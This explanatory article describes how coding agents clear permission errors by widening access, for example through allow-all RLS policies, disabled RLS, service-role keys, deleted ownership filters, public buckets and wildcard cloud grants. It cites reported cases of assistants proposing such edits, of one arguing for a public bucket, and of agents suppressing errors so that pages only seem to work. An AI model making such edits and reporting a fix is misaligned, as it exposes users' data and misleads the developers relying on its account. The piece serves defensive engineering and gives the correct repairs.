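# How coding agents loosen or remove access checks to make failing requests succeed

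## Access checks and how a coding agent repairs a failing request

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code, runs commands and receives the results, repeating these steps until it judges the task done. Some of the bug reports that developers give these agents are about a request that the software refused. The agent can fix the request, or it can weaken the rule that refused it. Weakening the rule is often the shorter edit, and a person looking at the page sees the same result either way.

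Take an invented but ordinary case. A bookkeeper opens an invoice that a colleague at her firm wrote, and the page shows "permission denied". The developer pastes the message to a coding agent and asks for a fix. The agent finds that the database lets each user read only the invoices that he or she created, and it adds one line:

`create policy fix_invoices on invoices using (true);`

The page loads, and the agent reports that the bug is fixed. The bookkeeper can now read her colleague's invoice, but so can every other customer of the application. Under common settings, anyone on the internet can read, edit and delete the invoices.

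The rule that the agent overrode is an access check, meaning any rule in code or configuration that decides whether a caller may perform an operation on a piece of data. The agent's line is a loosening edit, a change that lets some caller do something that the access checks previously refused and the owner did not intend to allow. The owner wanted the bookkeeper to have access, so some widening was correct, but the agent's line also let everyone else in.

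### Who is calling, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who a caller is, usually through a password or a login token, and authorization determines what that caller may do. The application had correctly identified the bookkeeper when she logged in, so her problem was with authorization, and changing the login page would not have fixed it.

An application can hold its access checks in several places:

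- Route middleware is code that runs before the handler for a web address and turns away callers who lack a session or a role.
- An ownership filter is a condition in application code that limits a query to records belonging to the current user, such as `where owner_id = ?` with the user's number filled in.
- A database policy does similar work inside the database, whichever program sends the query.
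- Storage rules govern uploaded files.
- Cloud permissions decide which accounts and programs may touch a storage bucket, a queue or a server.

Most requests must pass more than one access check. A developer who sees a failure in the browser often cannot tell which check blocked the request.

### The public key

In an older style of web application, the browser connects only to the owner's server, and only the server holds a database password. Supabase, a hosting service built around the PostgreSQL database, and Firebase, Google's comparable product, let code in the browser query the data directly. That code needs a key to identify the project, so every visitor's browser downloads the key. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* points out that anyone can extract it from the page's JavaScript.

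Supabase's publishable key (the "anon key" in older projects) is exposed by design. The company's *Securing your data* describes it as safe to expose, provided that the database rules are on and grant no more than the application needs. A visitor with the key can write requests by hand and skip every check in the browser code, such as a hidden button, so the database itself must refuse requests that the visitor is not allowed to make.

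Supabase maps each request to a database role: `anon` for callers who have not logged in, `authenticated` for those who have, and `service_role` for trusted servers. The credential for `service_role`, called the service-role key, bypasses row-level security. In 2025 Supabase introduced publishable keys for low-privilege access and revocable secret keys for elevated access, so newer projects use a secret key instead of the service-role key. Row-level security does not restrict a server program that uses either of these elevated credentials, so an ownership filter in the program's code may be the only thing separating one customer's records from another's.

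### Row-level security

Row-level security (RLS) is a PostgreSQL feature that uses policies to control which rows each caller may read or change. It works alongside grants, an older mechanism that controls whether a role may perform an operation on a table at all. A request must pass both checks, and Supabase's *Row Level Security* warns that adding policies does not remove any grants.

While row-level security (RLS) is off, a caller with a grant on a table can access every row. Once the owner turns RLS on, ordinary callers can't see or change any rows unless a policy allows it. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* calls this default deny. If RLS is turned off again, the policies remain but PostgreSQL ignores them, so a developer can see a strict-looking list of policies on a table whose rows are all open to any caller with a grant.

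A policy is a rule attached to a table, and it can have two conditions. `USING` determines which existing rows a caller may read, update or delete. `WITH CHECK` determines whether the row that results from an insert or update is allowed. An update needs both checks, because a user who may edit her own invoice should not be able to transfer it to another user. If a policy covers updates or all commands and has no `WITH CHECK`, PostgreSQL uses the `USING` condition for both, as Postgres Pro's *CREATE POLICY* states.

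Several policies can apply to the same query. By default a policy is permissive, and PostgreSQL joins permissive policies with OR. A developer can also declare a policy restrictive, and PostgreSQL joins those with AND. With permissive conditions P and restrictive conditions R, a row gets through when

(P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₘ) and R₁ and R₂ and … and Rₙ

is true, and at least one P has to exist. Set any single P to "true" and the whole bracket is true, whatever the other permissive policies contain. A policy of that sort is an allow-all policy, one whose condition excludes no row.

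Most of the damage from the agent's line in the invoicing case comes from what it leaves out. It specifies no command or role, so it covers reads, inserts, updates and deletes by everyone, including the anonymous role. It has no `WITH CHECK`, so the always-true condition applies to new rows too. Because it is permissive, the careful policy that was there before remains in the schema but no longer restricts anyone. Only the grants still limit a visitor's access to the table.

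PostgreSQL never applies row-level security policies to superusers or roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute, and it applies them to a table's owner only if the owner has set `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. A view (a saved query that behaves like a table) normally runs with the rights of its creator, which on Supabase is usually the powerful `postgres` role, so a view over a protected table returns rows that the policies would otherwise hide. From PostgreSQL 15 on, setting `security_invoker = true` on the view applies the caller's policies instead. A "security definer" function also runs with its creator's rights.

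### What a new Supabase table allows

For years Supabase gave all three roles the grants to read, insert, update and delete on every new table in the `public` schema, where an application's tables go by default, so a table was reachable from the browser as soon as it was created. Supabase (2026) announced on 28 April 2026 that it would end these automatic grants. Developers could opt out of them from that day, and on 30 May Supabase began making the opt-out the default for new projects, over some weeks. Existing projects were to follow on 30 October, a date that Supabase's *Changelog* still listed early that month. Tables that already exist keep their grants.

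The defaults therefore depend on a project's age and settings. According to Supabase's undated guide *Securing your API*, existing projects make the grants automatically and the change is under way. The guide includes a query that lists what a project grants on new tables, and running it is the only safe way to know.

RLS has a separate default, which depends on how the table is created. Supabase enables RLS on tables made in its graphical dashboard, but not on tables made in the SQL editor or through any other tool, unless the developer has set the project up to do so. Clubic reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex create their databases programmatically. On a project with the old grants, an agent that creates a table this way without enabling RLS therefore makes it publicly accessible. The agent has failed to add a check rather than removed one, though the table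 is just as open to visitors.

One reason Supabase gave for the change is that agents and scripts now create tables without anyone reading the diff, whereas people used to review each schema change. The new default is safer, but a forgotten step now makes requests fail when it used to expose data silently, and a failing request is the kind of problem developers ask agents to fix.

### Errors and empty results

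PostgreSQL does not refuse in one uniform way. Supabase distinguishes these cases:

| Cause of the refusal | What PostgreSQL returns |
|---|---|
| The role lacks a grant | Error 42501, before any policy runs |
| The new row fails a `WITH CHECK` condition | Error 42501 |
| A `USING` condition filters the row out | No error, zero rows |

An example in the PostgreSQL manual shows all of them with a user named Alice. When she requests a whole table that includes a column of password hashes she may not read, she gets "permission denied". When she tries to set her login shell to a program outside the permitted list, she gets an error about the `WITH CHECK` option. When she tries to rename the administrator, PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 0`, which means the command ran but changed nothing.

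Empty results are hard to interpret because a correct query also returns one when nothing matches. An expired login can produce an empty result too. Supabase's `auth.uid()` function returns the caller's user ID, or null if the caller has no valid session. A comparison with null is never true, so a policy that compares this value with the row's owner matches no rows. Similarly, an update on a table that has an update policy but no read policy changes zero rows without raising an error.

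In the bookkeeper's case, the "permission denied" message came from the application, which prints it whenever a lookup returns no results. If PostgreSQL had produced the message, the cause would have been a missing grant, and the agent's new policy would have had no effect. For this reason, Supabase advises developers to check the grants before changing a policy.

A request can fail because of an error in the access policies rather than a denial of access. If two row-level security (RLS) policies each query the table the other protects, PostgreSQL aborts the query with an "infinite recursion" error. One remedy in Supabase's *RLS policy causes infinite recursion* is a security definer function that skips RLS on the table in question. This bypass can be a good repair if the function still restricts what it returns. The sample function in Supabase's main guide, for example, returns only the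 lists that the caller belongs to. Without that condition, the same repair would loosen access.

### The agent's loop

To fix the bookkeeper's bug, an agent reads the message and searches the code for the query behind it. It then proposes and applies an edit, repeats the request and checks the result. If the page still fails, the agent repeats these steps with the new message, and if the page loads, it usually stops.

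Several edits would end the loop. The agent could write a policy that admits members of the same firm, which is what the owner wants. It could also add the allow-all policy, turn RLS off, or move the query to a server that holds the service-role key. If the cause were an expired session, the right repair would be in the login code, and no access rule would need to change. The loop has no step that distinguishes these edits, since each can make the failing request succeed.

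The error message sometimes suggests a particular fix. When a grant is missing, PostgREST (the program that turns a Supabase database into a web API) returns the 42501 error with a hint that gives the statement to run, such as one granting read access to `anon`, the role for visitors who have not logged in. Supabase presents the hint as a way for agents to correct themselves. The hint correctly identifies the missing grant but doesn't address whether those visitors should be able to read the table. The grant does little harm if RLS is on and its policies are sound, but it makes every row public if RLS is off.

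An agent usually has the source code, the database schema, the error and the request for a fix, and often a live connection to a development database. That connection can mislead the agent. Only a table's owner may add policies or switch RLS on and off, so an agent that does such work on Supabase typically connects as `postgres`, a role that bypasses RLS. A query the agent runs over this connection returns every row, while the same query from the browser returns none, which makes the policy look like the bug.

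An agent repairing a failing request mainly lacks knowledge of what the owner intended. The schema records an invoice's creator and firm but not whether colleagues may read each other's invoices, and a developer who types "fix this" rarely adds that. Agents also leave some of the available information unused. In *AI Agents Know About Supabase. They Don't Always Use It Right*, Rodrigues (2026), writing for Supabase, lists habits the company kept seeing: agents skipped RLS policies on exposed tables, created views that bypass RLS, and relied on training data instead of checking the documentation. Rodrigues also describes a small test of six Supabase tasks, graded by a language model. One task was to create a view of all reports, and it counted as done only if the view respected the caller's policies. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 58% on its own, 50% with Supabase's tools, and 67% with the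 tools plus a page of written guidance. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 71%, 71% and 88% under the same conditions.

The sample is tiny, the vendor was testing its own product, and newer models have replaced both of these. The tasks also cover only checks that agents fail to write, so they provide no direct evidence about checks that agents remove. Still, every model set the view option correctly with the guidance loaded, so the models knew how to set it but had not recognised that it was needed.

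Telling the agent the rule may not be enough either. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, analysed five coding tools and concluded that coding agents treat a user's requirements as preferences when they should treat them as binding. The group's short summary gives no figures for access checks.

### Invariants and two sorts of test

The agent was missing a security invariant, a statement about access that must hold after every change, such as "no user can read another user's invoices". The right invariant for the bookkeeper's application is the slightly looser rule that nobody outside a firm can read the firm's invoices. The agent's repair violated this rule, but the repair she needed would not have.

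Developers check such statements with tests. A positive test confirms that an allowed request succeeds, such as the bookkeeper's request for her colleague's invoice. A negative test confirms that a forbidden request is refused or returns nothing, as when a customer from another firm asks for the same invoice and gets no rows. The agent in the example in effect ran the positive test when it reloaded the page.

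A negative test takes some care to write because some refusals raise no error. Supabase's sample test suite for a table of user profiles has 14 assertions. Four test permitted actions, and eight test forbidden ones, attempted either without logging in or as another logged-in user. The remaining two check the owner's profile after the other user's attempts to update and delete it. PostgreSQL only reports zero rows for those attempts, which doesn't prove that the profile survived, so the suite switches back to the owner and reads it again.

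## The edits that clear a permission error by widening access

Counting who can read what shows how far an edit opens a table. Take an `invoices` table with four rows, three owned by Ana and one by Ben. Three callers send requests: Ana, Ben, and an anonymous visitor who has copied the publishable key out of the page. Each caller can try to read each row, which makes 12 caller-row pairs. The owner of the application wants users to read only their own invoices, and this policy does that:

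```sql
create policy own_invoices on invoices
  for select to authenticated
  using ((select auth.uid()) = owner_id);
```

It permits 4 of the 12 pairs. Two looser rules permit more:

| Caller | Own invoices only | Any logged-in user | Allow-all policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Visitor | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The last column assumes that the anonymous role holds the read grant, as it does on tables in older Supabase projects.

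Ana's page requests only the invoices she owns, so it shows the same three under all of these rules. That filter only selects what to display. Ben can write his own request without it, and then the policy alone decides which invoices he gets. An agent that checks its work by loading Ana's page can't tell whether a rule allows access to 4 invoices or 12.

Most of the edits that follow clear several different errors. Behind each error is some particular fault, and the fault has a narrower repair.

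### Turning row-level security off

```sql
alter table invoices disable row level security;
```

This one line clears every failure caused by a policy, including empty results and rejected inserts, but not failures caused by a missing grant. It allows reads for all 12 pairs, and on a table with Supabase's old default grants, the visitor can also change or delete the four invoices.

Suppose Ana presses "delete" on an invoice and nothing happens. The table has a policy for reading and none for deleting, so PostgreSQL deletes zero rows and raises no error. With RLS off the button works. The correct repair is to add the policy that was missing:

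```sql
create policy delete_own on invoices
  for delete to authenticated
  using ((select auth.uid()) = owner_id);
```

Supabase recommends a separate policy for each of the four operations, because a single policy covering all of them doesn't show which operation its author meant to allow.

Turning RLS off can also be a legitimate diagnostic test. Supabase's *Why is my select returning an empty data array* recommends it, because if the query then works, the caller had no matching policy. For policies that depend on a login, the guide also suggests pointing the policy at `anon` and setting its condition to `TRUE`. If that works, the request arrived without a logged-in user. Both diagnoses are sound, but either edit loosens access if it stays in place, and the guide includes no step for undoing it. An agent following the guide would normally stop once the page works, which happens halfway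 through the procedure.

Developers can test for the cause without widening access. The guide also gives a small temporary function that returns the contents of the caller's login token. If the role in the token is `anon`, Ana's request reached the database without her identity, and the bug is in the login code. PostgreSQL has a setting for checking whether policies are affecting the query. According to the PostgreSQL manual, `set row_security = off` makes the database raise an error when a policy would filter the results. Despite its name, the setting does not bypass the policies. A developer who runs Ana's query under her role with this setting gets an error instead of an empty list.

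### Adding an allow-all policy

```sql
create policy allow_read on invoices
  for select using (true);
```

The old policy, `own_invoices`, is still in place. When Ben requests one of Ana's invoices, `own_invoices` evaluates to false and `allow_read` to true. Both policies are permissive, so Ben can read the invoice if either one is true. The same applies to every other pair of user and invoice that `own_invoices` used to exclude, so the number of permitted pairs rises from 4 to 12.

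This edit is hard to spot in review. Projects usually record schema changes as a series of files called migrations. The strict policy stays unchanged in an early migration, and the agent adds the allow-all policy in a later one. The diff has only added lines, so a reviewer looking for a removed check won't find one.

If the developer had declared the ownership rule restrictive and applied it to every role, it would still permit only 4 pairs alongside a permissive allow-all policy, because each row would have to pass both policies. If the restrictive rule had kept its `to authenticated` clause, it would not cover the visitor, who could then read all four invoices, and the total would be 8.

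With `for select` in place, Ben can read Ana's invoices, but the other policies still control what he can change. The PostgreSQL manual uses this combination as a legitimate design for a table of users, where everyone can see every row but edit only their own. Supabase uses an always-true read policy for a feed of public announcements. So `using (true)` is a mistake on invoices only because of what the owner wants, which the SQL doesn't record.

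An agent may widen access when an insert fails because the table has no *read* policy. Suppose a table's only policy lets users insert invoices in their own name. Ana saves a new invoice, and the application requests the stored row back to display it. The database runs this as an `INSERT ... RETURNING`, so according to the PostgreSQL documentation, the new row must satisfy the read policies as well as the insert policies. Because there are no read policies, PostgreSQL rejects the whole insert with "new row violates row-level security policy".

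That message makes the insert policy look too strict. An agent that loosens it to `with check (true)` gets the same error again, and Ana can now create invoices in Ben's name. A policy that allows every operation on every row clears the error because it also covers reads. A developer's question on a help forum, *Unable to create a new record in a table*, describes the same symptoms. The table had only an insert policy. A request to insert a row and return it failed with error 42501, and the insert succeeded once the developer disabled RLS. A missing read policy would explain both results.

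The correct fix is a read policy with the same condition as the insert policy, which in Ana's case is `own_invoices`. If the application doesn't need the returned row, it can also stop requesting it.

File uploads don't offer that second option. Supabase's *Storage error* explains that its storage service always requests the new row, so a user with a correct upload policy but no read policy gets a 403 error on every upload. Rodrigues notes that replacing an existing file takes insert, select and update policies.

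An agent can make a similar mistake with updates by writing `with check (true)` to clear an error. Ana can then reassign her invoice to Ben, even if the policy's `USING` condition requires her to own it. If the policy has no `WITH CHECK`, PostgreSQL applies the `USING` condition to the updated row too, so the reassignment fails. IndiaNIC, a software firm that sells reviews of AI-written code, wrongly warns that omitting `WITH CHECK` lets a user hand a row over to someone else.

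### Requiring only that the caller is logged in

Supabase suggests writing ownership policies with two conditions, so that the handling of logged-out callers is explicit:

```sql
using (auth.uid() is not null and auth.uid() = owner_id)
```

Deleting the second half makes Ana's page load, whatever was wrong with the comparison. The policy then permits 8 pairs, so Ben can also read Ana's three invoices and Ana can read Ben's one. Writing `to authenticated using (true)` has the same effect. If either version is added as a new policy alongside `own_invoices`, it cancels the strict policy, as `allow_read` did, for everyone with a login.

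This edit is easier to defend than an allow-all policy because it blocks the visitor. How well it protects the invoices depends on how hard it is to get a login. If anyone can sign up, the visitor can fill in a form and then read all four invoices. Supabase can also create temporary accounts with no email address or password. It calls their holders "anonymous users" but gives them the `authenticated` role. If a project has this feature switched on, the visitor needs one extra request to read all four invoices.

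A fault in the login token can make the narrow condition look broken. Suppose a policy lets Ana read an invoice only if its firm matches the firm ID in her token. Supabase tokens can hold that ID in `user_metadata`, which users can edit through an ordinary call from the browser, or in `app_metadata`, which only trusted server code can write. Policies should therefore read from `app_metadata`. If the sign-up code stores the firm in `user_metadata` instead, the policy gets null and matches no rows, so Ana can't see any of her own data even though she has logged in correctly and her token is valid.

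Ceylan, in *Send a read-only agent first*, describes an application with this fault. An agent had worked on the application for three hours, and logged-in queries were still coming back blocked. A second agent, which was not allowed to edit anything, found the mismatch in two minutes by comparing the sign-up code with the policies. (It is one person's account of one project, but the bug itself is easy to reproduce.)

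There are two tempting ways to get this wrong. The agent can drop the firm condition and require only a login, which gives 8 pairs. Or it can make the two places match by editing the policy:

```diff
- using (firm_id = (auth.jwt() -> 'app_metadata'  ->> 'firm_id'))
+ using (firm_id = (auth.jwt() -> 'user_metadata' ->> 'firm_id'))
```

This edit, which looks like a typo correction, lets Ben read Ana's three invoices by setting his own firm ID to that of her firm and refreshing his token. Until he does, Ana sees her three, Ben sees his one, and the count of caller-invoice pairs is still 4. The count has to include access that callers can gain by changing their own details, and by that measure this edit is about as bad as requiring only a login.

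The correct repair is to have the sign-up code write the firm ID to `app_metadata` from the server and to leave the policy unchanged. Existing accounts need the same correction. Users also need new tokens, because a token keeps its old contents until it is refreshed. If an agent makes the repair but retests with Ana's old token, the page will still be empty, and the agent may wrongly abandon the repair.

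### Switching to the service-role key

```js
// Before: the request carries Ana's login token
const db = createClient(url, publishableKey,
  { global: { headers: { Authorization: `Bearer ${token}` } } })

// After: the request carries the server's own key
const db = createClient(url, process.env.SUPABASE_SERVICE_ROLE_KEY)
```

The second client skips every policy on every table, so it avoids the errors that policies cause. IndiaNIC says such keys usually get into server code because a policy blocked something during development and using one was the fastest way around it.

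Who gains access depends on the rest of the server program. If the route takes the user's ID from a verified session and fetches only that user's invoices, the count stays at 4. If it returns any invoice the caller requests, every logged-in user can read all four, for a total of 8. If it also doesn't require a login, the total is 12. In all three cases, the database no longer catches a mistake in the route. Some jobs, such as nightly maintenance or handling messages from a payment provider, need the key because no user is present whose policies could apply, but Ana's invoice page does not need it.

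Often the server never forwarded Ana's token, so the database treated her as a visitor. Forwarding the token fixes the error.

Switching to the service-role key doesn't always clear the error. Supabase's *Why is my service role key client getting RLS errors* explains that the database determines access from a request's `Authorization` header, not from the key the program started with. Client libraries for server-rendered pages read the user's session from cookies and put it in that header in place of the service-role key. The request then runs under that user's policies and fails as before. Signing up a new user through the same client has the same result. Adding `service_role` to a policy doesn't help, because that role bypasses policies. An agent that takes the repeated error as proof that the policies are broken will probably loosen them, leaving the project with both weaker policies and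 a key in its code that bypasses them.

The worst version puts the key in browser code. In Next.js, a common web framework, any setting whose name begins with `NEXT_PUBLIC_` goes to every visitor, so renaming a variable is enough to publish the key. Anyone who copies it can read, change and delete everything in the database's exposed tables, including invoices. Supabase's *API keys* describes a partial safeguard in the newer secret keys. The service checks the `User-Agent` header and returns a 401 error when the request comes from a browser. The page then fails, which reveals the mistake early, but someone who has already copied the key can still use it from a script that sends a different `User-Agent`.

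### Wrapping the query in a function or a view

An agent can also get past the policies by moving the failing query into a security definer function:

```sql
create function get_invoices() returns setof invoices
  language sql security definer
  as $$ select * from invoices $$;
```

PostgreSQL lets every role run a new function unless someone revokes that right, and Supabase's web API exposes functions in the `public` schema, so a visitor can call a new function there. This opens all 12 pairs. The visitor can read the table even without a read grant, because inside the function PostgreSQL checks the creator's grants instead of the caller's.

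Security definer functions are nonetheless the standard fix for recursive policies. Suppose Ana wants to share an invoice with Ben, which raises the correct count from 4 to 5. The developer adds an `invoice_shares` table. The policy on `invoices` queries `invoice_shares` to check whether the caller is on the list, and the policy on `invoice_shares` queries `invoices` to check whether the caller owns the invoice. Each query triggers the other, so PostgreSQL stops with error 42P17, "infinite recursion detected in policy". This happens for everyone the policies cover, so Ana can't read even her own three invoices. A single table can cause the same error, for instance when the policy on a `members` table queries `members` to check whether the caller is a member.

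Disabling RLS on either table clears the error. So does `get_invoices`. The correct repair lets one lookup skip the policies and restricts what that lookup returns:

```sql
create function private.shared_with_me() returns setof uuid
  language sql stable security definer set search_path = ''
  as $$ select invoice_id from public.invoice_shares
        where user_id = (select auth.uid()) $$;
```

The policy on `invoices` then admits rows that the caller owns or whose ID is in this list. Because the function reads `invoice_shares` as its creator, that table's policy never runs, which ends the circular reference. The function's last line applies the restriction that the policy would have applied. Without that line, any user could read every invoice that has been shared with anyone.

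The function is in a `private` schema that the web API doesn't expose. The empty `search_path` forces it to use full table names, so a caller can't create an object with the same name and have the function run it with the creator's privileges. Supabase also revokes everyone's right to run the function, then grants it only to logged-in users. If an agent creates the function under a role that can't bypass RLS, the recursion continues.

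Views need less explanation, because the harmful and the correct version differ by one setting:

```sql
create view invoice_list as select * from invoices;

create view invoice_list with (security_invoker = true)
  as select * from invoices;
```

The first view returns all four invoices to anyone with a grant on it, and the second view returns only the invoices that the caller's policies allow. If an agent points Ana's page at the first view, her list will no longer be empty. If a faulty policy caused the empty list, the second view will also be empty, which is correct, but the policy will still need to be repaired.

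### Granting more than the request needs

When PostgreSQL itself reports "permission denied for table invoices", the missing piece is usually a grant, and Ana needs only this:

```sql
grant select on invoices to authenticated;
```

A broader statement clears the error as well:

```sql
grant select, insert, update, delete
  on all tables in schema public to anon, authenticated;
```

Supabase publishes a similar statement for developers whose applications broke when they gave up the automatic grants, and advises them to revoke access to private tables one by one afterwards. The broad grant does little damage on `invoices` because RLS is on. The visitor passes the grant check but fails the policy, so the count for reading stays at 4. But the visitor can now read and change every row in any other table in the schema that has RLS off, and nobody working on Ana's bug has a reason to look at those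 tables.

Some 42501 errors need no new grant. Supabase's *Database API 42501 errors* lists several. If the owner has blocked access to one column, such as an internal note on each invoice, `select *` fails because it includes that column. The fix is to select only the columns the page uses. Supabase also deliberately bars its web-facing roles from certain internal schemas, including `auth`, where it keeps user accounts. Policy conditions run with the caller's rights, so if the policy on `invoices` looks something up in a table that Ana may not read, she gets "permission denied" for a table her page never mentions. Granting her access to that table would expose its contents, but a narrow security definer function can do the lookup without exposing them.

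### Deleting an ownership filter or a route check

Many applications don't use RLS at all and rely on an ownership filter in the server's query, which an agent can delete:

```diff
- select * from invoices where id = $1 and owner_id = $2
+ select * from invoices where id = $1
```

This edit clears "invoice not found" on a page that shows a single invoice. Ana can now open her invoice, but Ben can open it too by changing the number in the address bar, so the count is 8 with a login still required. Security specialists call this flaw broken object-level authorization, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, ranked it first among API risks in 2023. Replacing sequential invoice numbers with long random ones makes the addresses harder to guess, but the server still sends the invoice to anyone who has the address.

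The filter may have failed because it compared two different kinds of ID. Many applications give each user a login ID and a separate profile ID. If `owner_id` holds profile IDs and the server fills in the login ID, the query matches nothing. The correct fix is to look up Ana's profile ID first and keep the filter.

Route middleware is a similar case one step earlier in the request:

```diff
- app.get('/api/invoices/:id', requireLogin, getInvoice)
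+ app.get('/api/invoices/:id', getInvoice)
```

Removing `requireLogin` clears a 401 or 403 error. If the query in `getInvoice` still has the ownership filter, a visitor who isn't logged in has no user ID and gets nothing, so the count stays at 4. But if an agent deleted the filter in an earlier session, removing `requireLogin` raises the count from 8 to 12. Each edit can look acceptable to a reviewer who assumes the other check is still there.

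The 401 often occurs because the browser never sent Ana's session cookie. Browsers leave cookies out of script requests to a different site unless the code asks for them, so the error can start when a developer moves the API to its own domain. The developer can fix it by changing the request and the server's cross-site settings.

Occasionally a route should not require a login. For example, a payment provider may call a route to report a paid invoice, but it has no account in the application. The route still needs a check to replace the login, usually verification of the cryptographic signature that the provider attaches to its messages. The exemption should cover only that route.

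### Opening Firebase rules and storage buckets

Firestore, the document database in Google's Firebase, has a rules file that does the job of policies. The equivalent of an allow-all policy is short:

```
match /invoices/{id} {
  allow read, write: if true;
}
```

It clears "Missing or insufficient permissions", and it lets all three callers read, change and delete all four invoices. The equivalent of the login-only rule is `if request.auth != null`, which permits 8 pairs for reading. A correct read rule compares the owner:

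```
allow read: if request.auth != null
            && request.auth.uid == resource.data.ownerId;
```

Firestore rules also combine with OR. If a broad rule for the whole database allows a request, a strict rule for `invoices` can't block it, so the strict rule can stay in the file and have no effect.

Firestore can return a misleading permission error even when the access rule is correct. PostgreSQL removes the rows that a caller may not read and returns the rest, but Firestore rejects the whole query unless the query's own conditions guarantee that every result is allowed. If Ana's page requests all invoices, Firestore rejects the request, although she is entitled to three of them. The fix is to add the condition `where('ownerId', '==', uid)` to the query and leave the rule as it is. An agent used to PostgreSQL, where such a condition is optional, could easily conclude that the rule is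 wrong.

Files have their own switch. Suppose the application keeps a PDF of each invoice in a private storage bucket on Supabase, and the download link on Ana's page is broken. This statement repairs the link:

```sql
update storage.buckets set public = true where id = 'invoices';
```

Making a storage bucket public lets anyone who has a file's address download it without logging in. If the files have names like `1042.pdf`, a visitor can try successive numbers and download them all. Uploads and deletions still need a policy, so an agent that makes the bucket public to fix a failed upload exposes the files without fixing the upload. The correct fix for a failing download link is a signed address, which the server creates for a user who is allowed to read the file and which expires after a short time.

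### Wildcard cloud permissions

On Amazon's cloud the same invoice PDFs might sit in an S3 bucket, which the application's server reads under a permission policy of its own. When the server gets "AccessDenied", an agent can write:

```json
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*" }
```

Ana, Ben and the visitor gain nothing directly, and the count for invoices stays where it was. The server gains everything: it may now delete backups, read other applications' data and create new accounts, unless some other rule expressly forbids it. A bug in the invoice page that used to put one bucket at risk now puts the company's whole cloud account at risk. The narrow grant names one action and one bucket:

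```json
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoice-files/*" }
```

Amazon's error messages usually name the action the server lacked permission for, so an agent often has enough information to grant only that permission. But if a program requests a file that doesn't exist and has no permission to list the bucket's contents, S3 returns "AccessDenied" instead of "not found", because "not found" would reveal something about the bucket. The server may already have the right permissions and be requesting the wrong file name. A wildcard grant then changes the error to "not found", which looks like progress even though Ana still can't get the PDF.

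## Reported cases and what studies have measured

Coding agents have made or proposed some of these edits in real projects, but first-hand accounts are scarce and most are only a sentence or two long. The better-known cases are applications that were found to be exposed, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether anyone had removed a check. Several research groups have also counted vulnerabilities in agents' code, and one of them uses a category close to the loosening of an access check.

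### First-hand reports

The most direct account comes from Reya Vir, a researcher at Columbia University. Vir (2026), in *The Reality of Vibe Coding*, writes about "vibe coding", the practice of describing an application in plain language and leaving the code to an agent. According to Vir, her group saw agents take out validation checks, relax database policies and switch off authentication because these were causing runtime errors. She also gives an example of her own. A request for data failed with "Permission Denied", and the assistant suggested this:

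```sql
CREATE POLICY "Allow public access" ON users FOR SELECT USING (true);
```

This is the allow-all policy from the invoices example, applied to a table of users. Vir writes that it made the entire database public, which overstates its reach. It only allows reading that one table, and a visitor would still need the read grant, though exposing a table of users is still serious.

She also writes that the policy fixes the error. That is plausible if the application produced the message, as it did for the bookkeeper, but not if PostgreSQL produced it because a grant was missing.

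Vir says this happens "constantly" with Supabase and Firebase, but she gives no count. She doesn't name the tool or the model behind the example, or say whether anyone applied the policy. Her list also covers more than access checks. For example, a validation check may only test that an email address is well formed, and removing that check gives nobody new access.

Her article draws on a study by DAPLab, her group at Columbia. The group built more than 15 applications step by step with Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit, finishing its tests in November 2025. It recorded every failure and sorted the hundreds it found into nine patterns. One of the nine is security vulnerabilities. The group's example is an agent that never wrote a check to separate ordinary users from administrators, so ordinary users got answers from a private codebase.

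The group's own post reports no removed access check, so the claim rests on Vir's article. The closest pattern in the post is that agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep the application running. In one example, the code caught a failed call, logged it where only a developer would look, and left the user with a "Generating…" message that never went away. Like removing an access check, hiding an error can make a page seem to work, though it doesn't widen anyone's access.

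Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes a case from its marketing department. A colleague who was not an engineer had used Gemini, Replit and Claude to build a prototype that assembled branded videos, and a team was preparing it for use by 10,000 employees. The AI assistant recommended making the storage bucket public, or setting the files to "anyone with the link". When the team objected, the assistant answered that every company does it. It offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. A public bucket could have exposed unreleased brand material and audience data.

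Before running the code, the same team also found a service account (a login for a program) whose role let it create access tokens and reach databases far beyond its task. The role resembles the wildcard cloud permission in the invoices example.

Thoughtworks doesn't say that the assistant made either suggestion in response to a failing request, so both may have come during the project's initial setup. Still, when discussing the bucket, the assistant argued for the open solution first, even though it had a secure one available. A developer less confident about security would probably have accepted the argument.

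None of these accounts involves a deleted ownership filter. Such a deletion would also be hard to recognise from outside. Someone who changes an invoice number in the address bar and sees a stranger's invoice can tell that the filter is missing, but not whether it was removed or never written.

### Exposed applications with an unknown history

The same difficulty affects two cases often cited in discussions of agents and database security. One is CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities concerning Lovable, a service that generates web applications from descriptions. According to the summary in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), the databases behind these applications had insufficient row-level security policies, and attackers could reach users' data without logging in. The vulnerability's severity score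 is 9.3 out of 10.

"Insufficient" could describe several cases. The service may have created a table with no policy, created one with a policy that was too broad from the start, or written a strict policy and loosened it later when the person building the application complained about an error. Only the last case is a loosening edit.

The other case is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which Vir describes at the start of her article. She writes that the security firm Wiz found that a misconfigured Supabase database had exposed 1.5 million API keys and 35,000 email addresses. She attributes this to vibe coding and says that the developers missed vulnerabilities that agents had added. Shortly afterwards she claims that agents remove safety checks, but she doesn't describe any earlier version of the Moltbook database that refused requests for this data. Moltbook is therefore evidence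 of an open database built with agents, but not of an agent removing an access check. The same is true of the 16,000 exposed Supabase databases in Clubic's report.

Suppose a security researcher finds that a visitor can read all four of the invoices belonging to Ana and Ben, because RLS is off. Here are some ways that could have happened:

- An agent created the table with an SQL command and never enabled RLS.
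- An agent enabled RLS with a correct policy, then disabled it when the delete button didn't work.
- The developer disabled RLS in the dashboard while testing and forgot to restore it.
- An agent wrote the correct policy but never turned RLS on.

The researcher's request gets the same four rows in every case.

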